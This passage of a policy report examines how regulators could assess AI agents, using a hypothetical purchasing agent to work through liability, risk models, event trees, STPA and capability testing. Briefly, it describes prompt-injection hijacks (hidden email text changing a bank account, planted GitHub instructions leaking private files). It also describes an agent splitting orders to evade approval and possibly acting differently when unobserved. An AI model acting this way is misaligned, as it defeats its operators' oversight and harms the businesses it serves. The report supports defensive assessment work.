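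It would also be hard to verify. Faroldi says that with general agents, as with humans, an observer can't reliably tell real acceptance of a rule from mere compliance. A regulator that watched B's agent obey the rules in a test therefore couldn't know whether it would obey them elsewhere. The law also influences people partly because they can lose money or freedom, and it is unclear what an agent could lose. Faroldi asks for a study of this approach, including liability and mandatory insurance, before anyone legislates. He also wants the AI Office to commission an independent study of whether the three presuppositions hold for agents already on the market. That second study could start now and would show how many agents are narrow enough for ordinary risk assessment.

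### One agent, many companies

Gardhouse and colleagues object to the AI Act's focus on artifacts, meaning separate technical objects such as a model or a system. The Act's heaviest duties depend mainly on a system's intended use or a model's capabilities, so an agent can become riskier without triggering any of them. Raising an agent's payment limit, for example, changes neither the capabilities of A's model nor the intended use of B's software.

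California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act instead attach duties to large developers of advanced AI. This avoids some of the difficulty of classifying each system, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it can miss a highly capable agent from a small company. They suggest that regulators pay more attention to the tools, permissions and interfaces around agents, and use contract law, liability law and financial regulation, which already cover much of that environment.

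The focus on artifacts also makes it harder to deal with the fact that A, B and C each know only part of the risk, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem". The companies that make the agent's tools often have no role under the Act, because they provide neither a model nor an AI system. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts to make such suppliers share information. The AI Office may publish template terms for these contracts, but companies don't have to use them.

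The 2026 amendments help in one situation, where C changes the purpose of B's agent so that it becomes high-risk. C then becomes its provider, and B must supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give C access for testing. B can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not adapt the agent for high-risk uses. Where agents from several companies interact, nobody may have enough information to assess the risk, so Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect.

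British regulators have a simpler answer to who is responsible. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the forum of Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, states that organisations remain responsible for complying with the law even when their agents act autonomously. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the CMA, the competition regulator, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. ICO's *Tech futures agentic AI* states that organisations that develop, deploy or integrate agents remain responsible for complying with data protection law.

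The CMA's guidance concerns dealings with consumers, so it applies to C's purchasing agent only by analogy. Still, the principle suits a technology that changes quickly, because it doesn't depend on the model's version or the list of tools. It also gives C a reason to set a daily payment limit and to ask B difficult questions before buying.

But responsibility only determines who has to answer for harm, not how likely the harm is. C can be fully responsible for its agent and still have no way to find out how A's model reacts to forged emails. The DRCF paper acknowledges that responsibility may also become harder to establish when errors spread from one agent to another. Industry respondents told the regulators that monitoring every step of a decision by several agents was impractical, and asked for oversight of outcomes instead. Overseeing outcomes is reasonable for small, frequent errors,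 but a rare, severe error may do unacceptable harm the first time it happens. A regulator therefore still needs its own assessment of the agent.

### When an agent becomes a different system

Any assessment covers an agent as it was at a certain time, so the regulator also needs to know when the agent has become a different one. The AI Act's main concept for this is "substantial modification", defined in Article 3(23). A change to a system already on the market or in service is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

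- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements.
- The change affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The ordinary purchasing agent isn't high-risk, so B has no conformity assessment to compare it with. If the agent also judged creditworthiness, the definition would apply. Nannini and colleagues distinguish several ways in which such an agent can change. If it chooses among tools that B documented and tested, that isn't a substantial modification, because B planned for it. If it keeps training on C's data in a way that B didn't assess, that may well be a substantial modification. The hardest case is gradual drift, for example when the agent's stored notes build up over months or it finds new ways to combine its tools.

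An agent that picks up new tools while running creates a dilemma. Suppose the payment service adds a tool for instant transfers, which C can't easily reverse, and the agent starts to use it. If every new tool required a new assessment, B might have to start one every week, and each would be out of date before it was finished. If B had instead written "payment tools" into its original assessment, it could argue that it had foreseen the new tool. The agent would then be making payments that C can't stop, unlike its earlier ones, without anyone having assessed the change.

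Older product law doesn't resolve this. The European Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the Blue Guide, treats changed software as a new product if three conditions hold: the change alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment didn't anticipate; the hazard has changed or the risk has increased; and the modified product goes on the market or into service. Nannini and colleagues note that this test was designed for separate updates. An agent that changes through its own memory may have had no update and no new sale. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

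The rules for models are no more helpful here. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. B could add 50 tools without any training, so it would not become the model's provider.

B could define the assessed range by what tools can do rather than by their names. Its assessment could cover any tool that only reads data, and any payment under 5,000 euros that C can cancel within a day. A new price-comparison site would then be covered, but the instant-transfer tool would not. Someone would still have to check that each tool does what its description says, and the range would not rule out dangerous combinations of individually harmless tools.

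Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers detect drift by saving versions of the agent's tool list, memory and rules at regular intervals. Without these saved versions, a provider can't tell a real change from normal variation between runs. They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift can't be traced cannot lawfully go on the EU market. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so providers have some time to start keeping these records.

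### Sorting agents by their properties

Legal duties depend heavily on what an agent is for. In the catalogue by Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens CVs faces the full high-risk rules, while one that summarises meeting notes faces little more than transparency duties, although both may have the same architecture. To identify which agents could do the most damage, a regulator also needs to sort them by other properties.

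Autonomy is the most obvious property to assess. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The DRCF paper, which cites that work, names its five levels after the software's role: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. It placed most agents in use in March 2026 at the assistant or operator level. A regulator that asked companies for their agent's level would have to specify the scale, because "operator" refers to the user on the first scale and the software on the second.

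The purchasing agent is an operator on the DRCF scale, since it handles a limited workflow from start to finish. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, it has two levels, because C's staff are approvers for large invoices and observers for small ones. A regulator can also tell little about danger from autonomy alone. A program that plays online chess without supervision can be more autonomous than the purchasing agent but can damage almost nothing.

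Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this problem in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) by profiling each agent on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. The chess program scores low on efficacy, and the purchasing agent scores higher because it can spend money. The purchasing agent has a fairly simple goal and low generality, unlike a personal assistant that can do almost anything on a computer.

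Engin and Hand, also writing in 2025, track how decision authority, autonomy in carrying out a process, and accountability shift between people and AI systems, and propose thresholds at which oversight should be adjusted. This approach suits agents well, because C can change its agent on all three dimensions in an afternoon. But it requires a steady supply of information from C, which a regulator usually doesn't have.

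Singapore's framework, which sorts an agent's features by whether they affect the severity or the probability of harm, is the most practical of these for a company that wants to deploy one agent. According to *Agentic AI* (Chmura, 2026), the framework leaves open questions about systemic risks beyond single organisations. A regulator has to consider those risks, so it should also record how many copies of an agent are in use.

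### A profile of the purchasing agent

A short profile that combines these ideas could look like this. The number of customers is invented.

| Property | Purchasing agent | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts alone on invoices under 5,000 euros; staff approve larger ones | Nobody checks most payments beforehand |
| Tools | Email, browser, stock database, payment service | Outsiders can influence it through email and the web |
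| Permissions | Reads mail, edits stock records, pays; no daily limit | Small payments can add up to a large loss |
| Reversibility | C can restore stock records, but often can't recover payments | Stopping the agent may come too late |
| Reach | C's bank account, staff and suppliers | One failure stays fairly local |
| Number of copies | 800 customers of B | One weakness could affect all of them |

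The last row makes the largest difference to the assessment. If a fraudster gets five false invoices of 4,000 euros each past C's agent, C loses 20,000 euros. If the same emails work on all 800 copies, the total loss is 16 million euros. An assessor who looked only at C would miss that total, and one who looked only at B's software would miss how many customers have no daily limit.

With such profiles, a regulator could group similar agents and examine a sample from each group. One group might contain agents that read outside email and make payments that are hard to reverse, and another might contain research agents that can only read. The regulator would run more tests on the first group, especially on agents with many copies.

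The size of the sample depends on how common a flaw the regulator wants to find. If a share f of the agents in a large class has the flaw, and the regulator picks n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one flawed agent is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects one in ten agents, a regulator would need to test 29 agents. For a flaw that affects one in a hundred, it would need to test 299. Both figures assume that the test never misses the flaw, so real samples would have to be larger.

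The choice of agents matters as much as their number. If all 29 came from B's customers, they would share B's scaffold and probably most of its flaws, and the regulator would learn little about other developers' agents. It would be better to sample developers first, and then a few customers of each developer with different settings. Market surveillance authorities can already acquire samples of products for inspection, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. But agents in the same class vary more than toasters from the same production line, which are nearly identical. A good result for the class is therefore evidence that a flaw is rare, but it doesn't show that C's agent is free of it.

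A regulator also needs a list to sample from. The EU's database of AI systems is mainly for high-risk ones, so it wouldn't include most purchasing agents. The regulator could begin by asking A which companies pay for access to its model, and then ask those companies for profiles of their agents. Agents built on freely downloadable models would be harder to find, because their makers don't need an account with the model's developer.

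## Tracing how a chain of actions leads to harm

Once a regulator has picked an agent to examine, it has to work out how that agent could hurt someone, which takes more than a list of the agent's abilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses them and what defences are in place. A risk model therefore has to cover users and defences too, with an estimate for each step leading to harm where possible.

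Providers that sign the Code of Practice commit, in its safety and security chapter, to building such a model for each systemic risk (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025).

### The parts of a risk model

A risk model for one kind of fraud against the purchasing agent could have five parts:

1. **Source of danger.** The agent reads emails from outsiders and can make payments.
2. **Triggering event.** A fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice and changes the bank account.
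3. **Chain of actions.** The agent reads the invoice, finds a matching order, updates the supplier's bank details and pays 4,000 euros.
4. **Missed checks.** The amount is under 5,000 euros, so no member of staff sees it. B's software compares the invoice with the order but ignores the bank account.
5. **Harm.** C loses 4,000 euros and still owes the supplier.

To find such chains, the regulator needs to know everything the agent can do to the outside world. Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's most basic task under EU law to be listing all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects.

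The exercise is useful even before anyone estimates a probability. In this example, writing down the fourth part shows that nobody checks new bank accounts, which B could fix the same week.

### Four routes to harm

A payment can go wrong because somebody misuses the agent, the agent makes a mistake, an outsider takes control of it, or the agent pursues something nobody asked for.

| Route | Example | What its frequency depends on |
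|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a person | An employee of C has the agent pay invoices from a sham company he owns | How many people want to misuse the agent, and how much it helps them |
| Honest failure | The agent reads 60 boxes as 600 and orders ten times too much | The error rate in ordinary work |
| Hijacking by a third party | Hidden text in a supplier's email makes the agent change a bank account | How many attackers try, and how skilled they are |
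| Pursuit of something nobody asked for | The agent splits a 20,000-euro order into five so that it needn't wait for approval | What the model learned in training, and whether it behaves differently when unobserved |

Mistakes and attacks can lead to harm through the same tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because its user has an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, then mistakenly reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. The paper also cites a hijacking on the software platform GitHub, where planted instructions made an agent read private files and publish them. In both cases the agent read something private and then sent it out, so one rule against that sequence could prevent both.

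An agent's accidental mistakes and attacks on it need separate estimates. Testers can measure how often it makes mistakes in ordinary work, but they can't use that rate to estimate how often attacks will succeed, because an attacker keeps trying and reuses whatever works.

The fourth route is the hardest to recognise, since an agent that splits an order may have misunderstood the approval rule. If it splits orders only when approval would cause a delay, it is probably not making a random mistake. The agent can do this without malfunctioning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

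These routes describe how harm begins, whereas the Code sorts risks by the kind of harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers always have to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Misuse is the most obvious route to weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Hijacking can also lead to cyberattacks, because an attacker can turn someone else's agent into a tool. If an agent pursues something nobody asked for and people can't readily stop or correct it, that is a loss of control.

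Honest failure doesn't clearly fall under any of the four risks. A provider also has to look for other systemic risks, so a mistake that thousands of agents made at once could still count as one. But A could assess all four risks thoroughly and write nothing about the ordering errors that cost C the most money.

### How errors add up over many steps

Agents carry out long chains of actions, so even a low error rate can matter. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent of each other, the chance that all n steps go right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

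1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each step has a 0.5% chance of error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is about 39%. A check that catches 90% of errors lowers the rate of uncaught errors to 0.05% per step, and the chance of at least one in 100 steps to about 5%. A second check would lower that chance to about 0.5% if it caught 90% of the errors the first one missed.

Errors at different steps are often not independent. Most current risk models assume that their estimates are, which Jackson and colleagues consider "rarely justified". Suppose that in one run out of 200, the agent misunderstands a supplier's invoice format and gets all 100 steps wrong, while the other 199 runs are perfect. The average error rate is still 0.5% per step, but only 0.5% of runs contain an error, instead of the 39% expected if errors were independent. Those few runs go much worse than a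 model that assumes independence would predict.

Correlation also weakens checks. If B's second check is another copy of A's model, it will probably accept the same forged invoices as the first. Suppose ordinary errors make up 90% of the total, and each check catches all of them but none of the forgeries. The second check then catches nothing the first missed, and the chance of an uncaught error stays at 5%.

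Assuming that the stages of an attack are independent can make a capable model look safer than it is. If an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of five stages, the chance of completing all five is about 3% if the stages are independent, but 50% if an attacker who manages one stage manages them all. Jackson and colleagues expect something closer to the second case, because a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

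An analyst can calculate the exact chance that a whole chain succeeds by multiplying together each stage's chance of success given that all the earlier stages have succeeded. But the analyst has to know those conditional chances, and the number of possible connections between estimates rises quickly, from ten pairs among five estimates to 45 among ten.

The formula also counts every error as a failure, even one that the agent notices and repairs. If the agent repaired 80% of its errors, the chance of a lasting error in 100 steps would fall from 39% to about 10%. But while the agent can correct a wrong stock figure, it can't take back a payment. A clumsy repair can also do harm, as when an agent sees no confirmation of a payment and pays again. A regulator should therefore count the errors that remain uncorrected when the agent does something with outside effects. It also shouldn't use the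 formula alone to predict failure rates on long tasks from error rates on short ones.

### An event tree for the purchasing agent

An event tree starts from a trigger and branches at each point where more than one outcome is possible. All the numbers in this tree are illustrative. B's 800 customers each process about 1,000 invoices a month, so their agents carry out roughly 10 million tasks a year. One task in 100,000 starts a harmful chain of actions. The checks fail to stop 20% of these chains, and 10% of the chains that get through cause irreversible harm.

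| Outcome | Tasks a year |
|---|---|
| No harmful chain begins | 9,999,900 |
| A harmful chain begins and a check stops it | 80 |
| The chain gets through, but C can reverse the harm | 18 |
| The chain gets through and the harm is irreversible | 2 |

The last row comes from multiplying along the branch:

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 2.

To see which estimate matters most, the regulator can vary each one in turn by as much as it could plausibly be wrong. Changing every estimate by the same factor wouldn't rank them, because the tree multiplies its inputs, so making any of them ten times smaller makes the result ten times smaller.

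| Estimate | Result if ten times lower | Result if ten times higher | Plausible range | Result over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year: 10 million | 0.2 | 20 | 9 to 11 million | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Tasks that start a harmful chain: 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 to 20 |
| Chains not stopped: 20% | 0.2 | 10, since the share can't exceed 100% | 10% to 40% | 1 to 4 |
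| Unstopped chains with irreversible harm: 10% | 0.2 | 20 | 5% to 20% | 1 to 4 |

B can count the tasks, so the estimate of their number is nearly certain. The rate at which harmful chains begin is the least certain estimate, because it depends partly on attackers and can change overnight when one of them finds a trick that works. The regulator should focus most of its testing on that rate.

If all four estimates were at the same end of their plausible ranges, the result could be as low as 0.045 or as high as 88 irreversible harms a year. Such extremes are unlikely when the errors are unrelated, but more likely when they have a common cause, such as a skilled group of fraudsters who start more chains, evade more checks and choose payments that nobody can recover.

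The tree also gives a wrong answer if the analyst measures a share at the wrong branch. Suppose 10% of all harmful chains, or ten a year, involve instant transfers, which are too fast for any check to stop and impossible to reverse. All ten then cause irreversible harm, so there are at least ten such harms a year instead of two.

An average of two a year could mean two separate losses of 4,000 euros in most years, or no losses for decades and then one forged email that works on hundreds of customers in the same week. A regulator would respond differently to the second case, so it needs to know both the average and how losses could cluster.

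### Working backwards from the harm

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction from an event tree. The analyst starts with an outcome to avoid and asks which combinations of failures could produce it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of both methods was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

Suppose the outcome to avoid is that C pays a fraudster. For an invoice over 5,000 euros, the agent must accept the forgery and a member of staff must approve it. For a smaller invoice, the agent's mistake is enough. If the agent accepts 2% of forgeries and staff approve 10% of those they see, a large forgery succeeds 0.2% of the time and a small one 2% of the time. If the agent's mistakes are independent, a fraudster who sends five small forgeries has nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one through. Even if both percentages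 are wrong, the tree shows that small invoices are the weak point, because the fraud needs only one failure to succeed.

Fault trees work best when engineers can list in advance how each part might fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that engineers can do this for AI, because a language model's reasoning is opaque and its wrong answers can look like right ones. A fault tree also tends to direct attention to broken parts, but an agent can do damage even when every part works.

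Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, deals with that second problem. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it, and industries such as aviation use it. As *RL-STPA* (2026) explains, the method treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken components. Its five steps would look like this for the purchasing agent:

1. Define the losses to prevent. C must not lose money that it can't recover.
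2. Map who controls what, and what feedback they get. C's staff instruct the agent, the agent instructs the payment service, and the service reports back.
3. Look for control actions that could be unsafe, such as paying twice, paying before delivery, or paying into an unconfirmed account.
4. Ask why each might happen. If the payment service is slow to confirm, the agent may conclude that the payment failed and send another.
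5. Turn the answer into a requirement. The software must refuse a second payment for the same invoice.

Here the model, the software and the payment service all did what their makers designed them to do, and C still paid twice.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents that use tools. They begin with what each affected person values, derive the possible losses, and translate the resulting requirements into rules that software outside the agent enforces. A rule can block a sequence of tool calls, require it, allow it without asking the user, or allow it only if the user confirms. In a formal model of the calendar agent, an automatic checker quickly found ways for private data to leak, but once the rules were added it found none in any run up to a fixed length.

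That is strong evidence about the rules but weaker evidence about real agents, because the test used a mathematical model of the software. The rules also depend on correct labels, such as which data are private, and today's tools rarely provide them. Like Faroldi's measures of risk, the proposal is meant for agents with a specific task.

Such a rule appeals to a regulator mainly because it sits in B's software and can survive an update of A's model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) goes further and treats the update itself as a hazard. It requires safeguards to always match the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. If the model outgrows them, the system has to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Detecting the mismatch is the hard part because it requires an up-to-date measurement of what the model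 can do.

STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so a regulator that used it to list forty unsafe actions wouldn't know which to address first. It makes sense to use STPA to find the chains and an event tree to estimate how often the worst of them occur.

### Putting numbers on AI-enabled cyberattacks

Cyber offence is the systemic risk with the most developed numerical models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each they estimated

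annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success,

first without AI and then with it. They split the chance of success into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

The team took its figures for attacks without AI from incident data, case studies and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, it asked experts what an attacker could do with a model that solves a given task on one of two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine of the 43 experts invited took part, and all nine assessed the same scenario, ransomware against small companies. They each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again. The team drew thousands of random values from the ranges to get a distribution of total harm.

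With ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, one scenario required about 50 estimates per expert, and the process can take weeks or months. The team therefore used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other eight scenarios. On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

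This is awkward for a regulator of fast-changing agents, because the method quick enough to keep up gives a different total from the human experts. Nobody knows which total is closer to the truth. The human experts also made mistakes, and one apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure a third of it.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, it appeared to reduce the harm, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data supported. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

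Their model also became outdated quickly. When they ran it in October 2025, they used 55% as the best score on Cybench, one of the benchmarks that their model used to connect AI progress to harm. By July 2026 the best AI models scored about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected the benchmark for its own estimate because Cybench could no longer distinguish between strong models.

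Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from giving the public API access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Their central estimate is $67.9 billion a year beyond the harm cybercrime would cause without AI. About 73% of this additional harm comes from common attacks such as phishing and simple malware.

The inputs are much less certain than the figure suggests. The calculation starts from an estimated $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result changes in proportion to that estimate. The authors chose most of the other values themselves. They also left out how AI helps defenders. If better defences cancelled out all the additional harm from common attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

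With public access, however, the added harm stays far above 1 billion dollars a year across the whole range. The 1 billion dollar reference point comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which applies to a single incident, so the comparison is loose. With access only for vetted customers, the added harm is below 1 billion dollars a year on the central estimate but can exceed it near the top of the range. A regulator could give some weight to the finding on public access but would need better data on vetting and monitoring before relying on the finding on vetted access.

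For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to give any figure. They could describe the stages of an attack, but existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend on information. AI may make those stages much easier without raising the overall chance of success by much if the physical stages remain difficult, but few tests measure whether they do.

Other researchers want models that represent the connections between factors. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it. These can show, for instance, that better defences lower an attack's chance of success at several stages. But a standard network can't contain a loop, according to Jackson and colleagues. It would therefore be poorly suited to modelling a fraudster who sends more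 invoices each time the purchasing agent pays one.

### No official way to calculate the risk

The EU hasn't chosen among these methods. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) looked for an official method of calculating risk under the Act and found none, from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They studied how the Act classifies AI systems, but the rules for models have a similar gap. The Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, doesn't define the term. It also lets a provider express its estimate as a probability distribution, a range in euros, or a single word such as "moderate".

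Providers can therefore follow the rules and still produce results that nobody can compare. The event tree shows how much the choice of unit matters. The same agent causes an irreversible harm in only one task out of 5 million, but has an 86% chance of causing at least one over a year if the cases are independent.

Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could exploit such choices, a practice they call "risk hacking". A company that assigns zero probability to harms it has never observed has a reason to collect less data. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. The AI Office could apply this to agents by requiring companies to estimate the risk per task, per customer and per year, and to include a high estimate for harms that nobody has yet seen.

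They also question simply multiplying probability by severity, since a very severe but very unlikely harm can then look minor. In their reading, the Act puts severity first, because it bans some uses of AI whatever the probability of harm. A regulator following this approach would start with the most severe chains and estimate probabilities only for those, which would save effort. For the purchasing agent, the forged email that works on all 800 copies would be at the top of the list.

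### Whether rough numbers are better than none

Critics object that such numbers create false precision. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were sceptical of detailed models built on sparse data, where small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. A model also covers only the scenarios its builders thought of, so its total may be too low. People may also quote a figure like 67.9 billion dollars without its range.

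Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. If A states that one task in 100,000 starts a harmful chain, B can compare that with its logs and object that the true figure is one in 8,000. B could hardly argue if A had only called the risk of a forged payment "low". A regulator that refuses to use numbers still has to estimate the risk when it decides whether an agent is safe enough, even if nobody writes the estimate down.

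The reply is convincing for agents like the purchasing agent, which handle millions of tasks and leave records of their mistakes. B's payment logs would show within months whether an estimate was badly wrong. The objection is stronger for biological weapons or loss of control, where no such records exist. Unfortunately, these are among the risks the AI Office has to assess first.

Even there, a rough model can help with some decisions. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may disagree widely about the total harm but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most. That agreement is enough to choose a safeguard, but not to certify that a risk is below a limit. A regulator could therefore ask for numerical estimates with ranges in every case, and check whether its decision would be the same at both ends of the range. If it wouldn't, the regulator should next test the estimate responsible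 for the difference.

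## Measuring what agents can do without help

Some estimates in a risk model depend on what an agent can do. The purchasing agent can obviously pay a forged invoice, but testing is the only way to find out whether an agent built on A's model could break into a supplier's network or work alone for a week. In a capability test, testers give an agent a task, leave it alone and check whether it succeeds.

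### The parts of a capability test

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether an agent built on A's model could correct all of C's stock records without help. With invented numbers, the test could look like this:

| Part | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Correct 400 stock records using 90 supplier emails | The instructions leave out something C's staff would know |
| Environment | Copies of the database and mailbox on an isolated computer | A simulated tool behaves differently from the real one |
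| Scaffold | A simple loop that can read the emails and edit the records | A better scaffold would get more out of the model |
| Budget | Three hours and a fixed amount of text | The agent runs out before it finishes |
| Scoring | A program compares the final records with the correct ones | The program accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one |
| Repeated runs | Six attempts from the same starting point | A single attempt succeeds or fails by luck |

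Public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission had to make these choices when they tested agents together. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 158 tasks. Few public tests for agents existed, so the team adapted some tasks from chatbot tests, for example by changing "write instructions to do x" to "do x". All the tools were simulated, which made the test less realistic but prevented agents from causing real damage.

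Some of the original tests used a language model to simulate the tools. The team replaced these simulations with fixed tools, because a language model can reply differently each time, which makes runs hard to compare. Human annotators then judged the full record of each run, including every tool call, and could mark a run as "not applicable" if a technical fault made it impossible to assess. Without that option, a broken tool could make an agent seem to lack an ability.

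### How the time horizon works

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and gives technical assistance to the AI Office, produces the best-known measure of what agents can do. Its time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

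1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average.
2. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.
3. An agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
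5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times out of five.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

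Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of each of three lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 1 to 4 |

Making a task four times longer cuts the odds of success to a quarter, so b is 1. The 50% horizon is 4 hours and the 80% horizon is 1 hour. If people actually needed twice as long for every task, both horizons would double, even though the agent had done the same work.

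A horizon of 4 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon couldn't necessarily replace an employee for half a day, because METR's participants start with little background knowledge, so its tasks resemble work for a new hire or a freelancer. The tasks also come mainly from software and have answers that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a regulator can't infer the purchasing agent's ability from a horizon measured on these tasks.

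### Current levels

The 50% horizon of the best public models was about 12 hours in early 2026 and about a working week by November.

| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, longest measured by January 2026 | About 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | |
| Best public models, February to March 2026 | About 12 hours (5 to 61) | About 1.5 hours (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
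| Best models inside companies, same period | Probably 16 hours or more | Probably 3 to 4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | About a working week | |

The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The next two rows come from a risk report that METR published in May, as cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last row comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information and adds that the length of these tasks keeps doubling every few months.

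The difference between the 50% and 80% columns matters a great deal for an agent that handles money. A curve with horizons of 12 and 1.5 hours has a b of 2/3. If that curve held at higher success rates, the 90% horizon would be about 27 minutes and the 99% horizon about 44 seconds. These two figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. But a purchasing agent that succeeded 99% of the time would still get ten of C's 1,000 monthly invoices wrong, so C can learn very little from the headline figure of a working week about whether to leave the agent unsupervised.

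### Error bars and the shortage of long tasks

The range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is wide because the model solved most of the tasks. To locate the point where an agent fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

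The published range also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it treats human times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons without that assumption, and the ranges widened by 14%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate.

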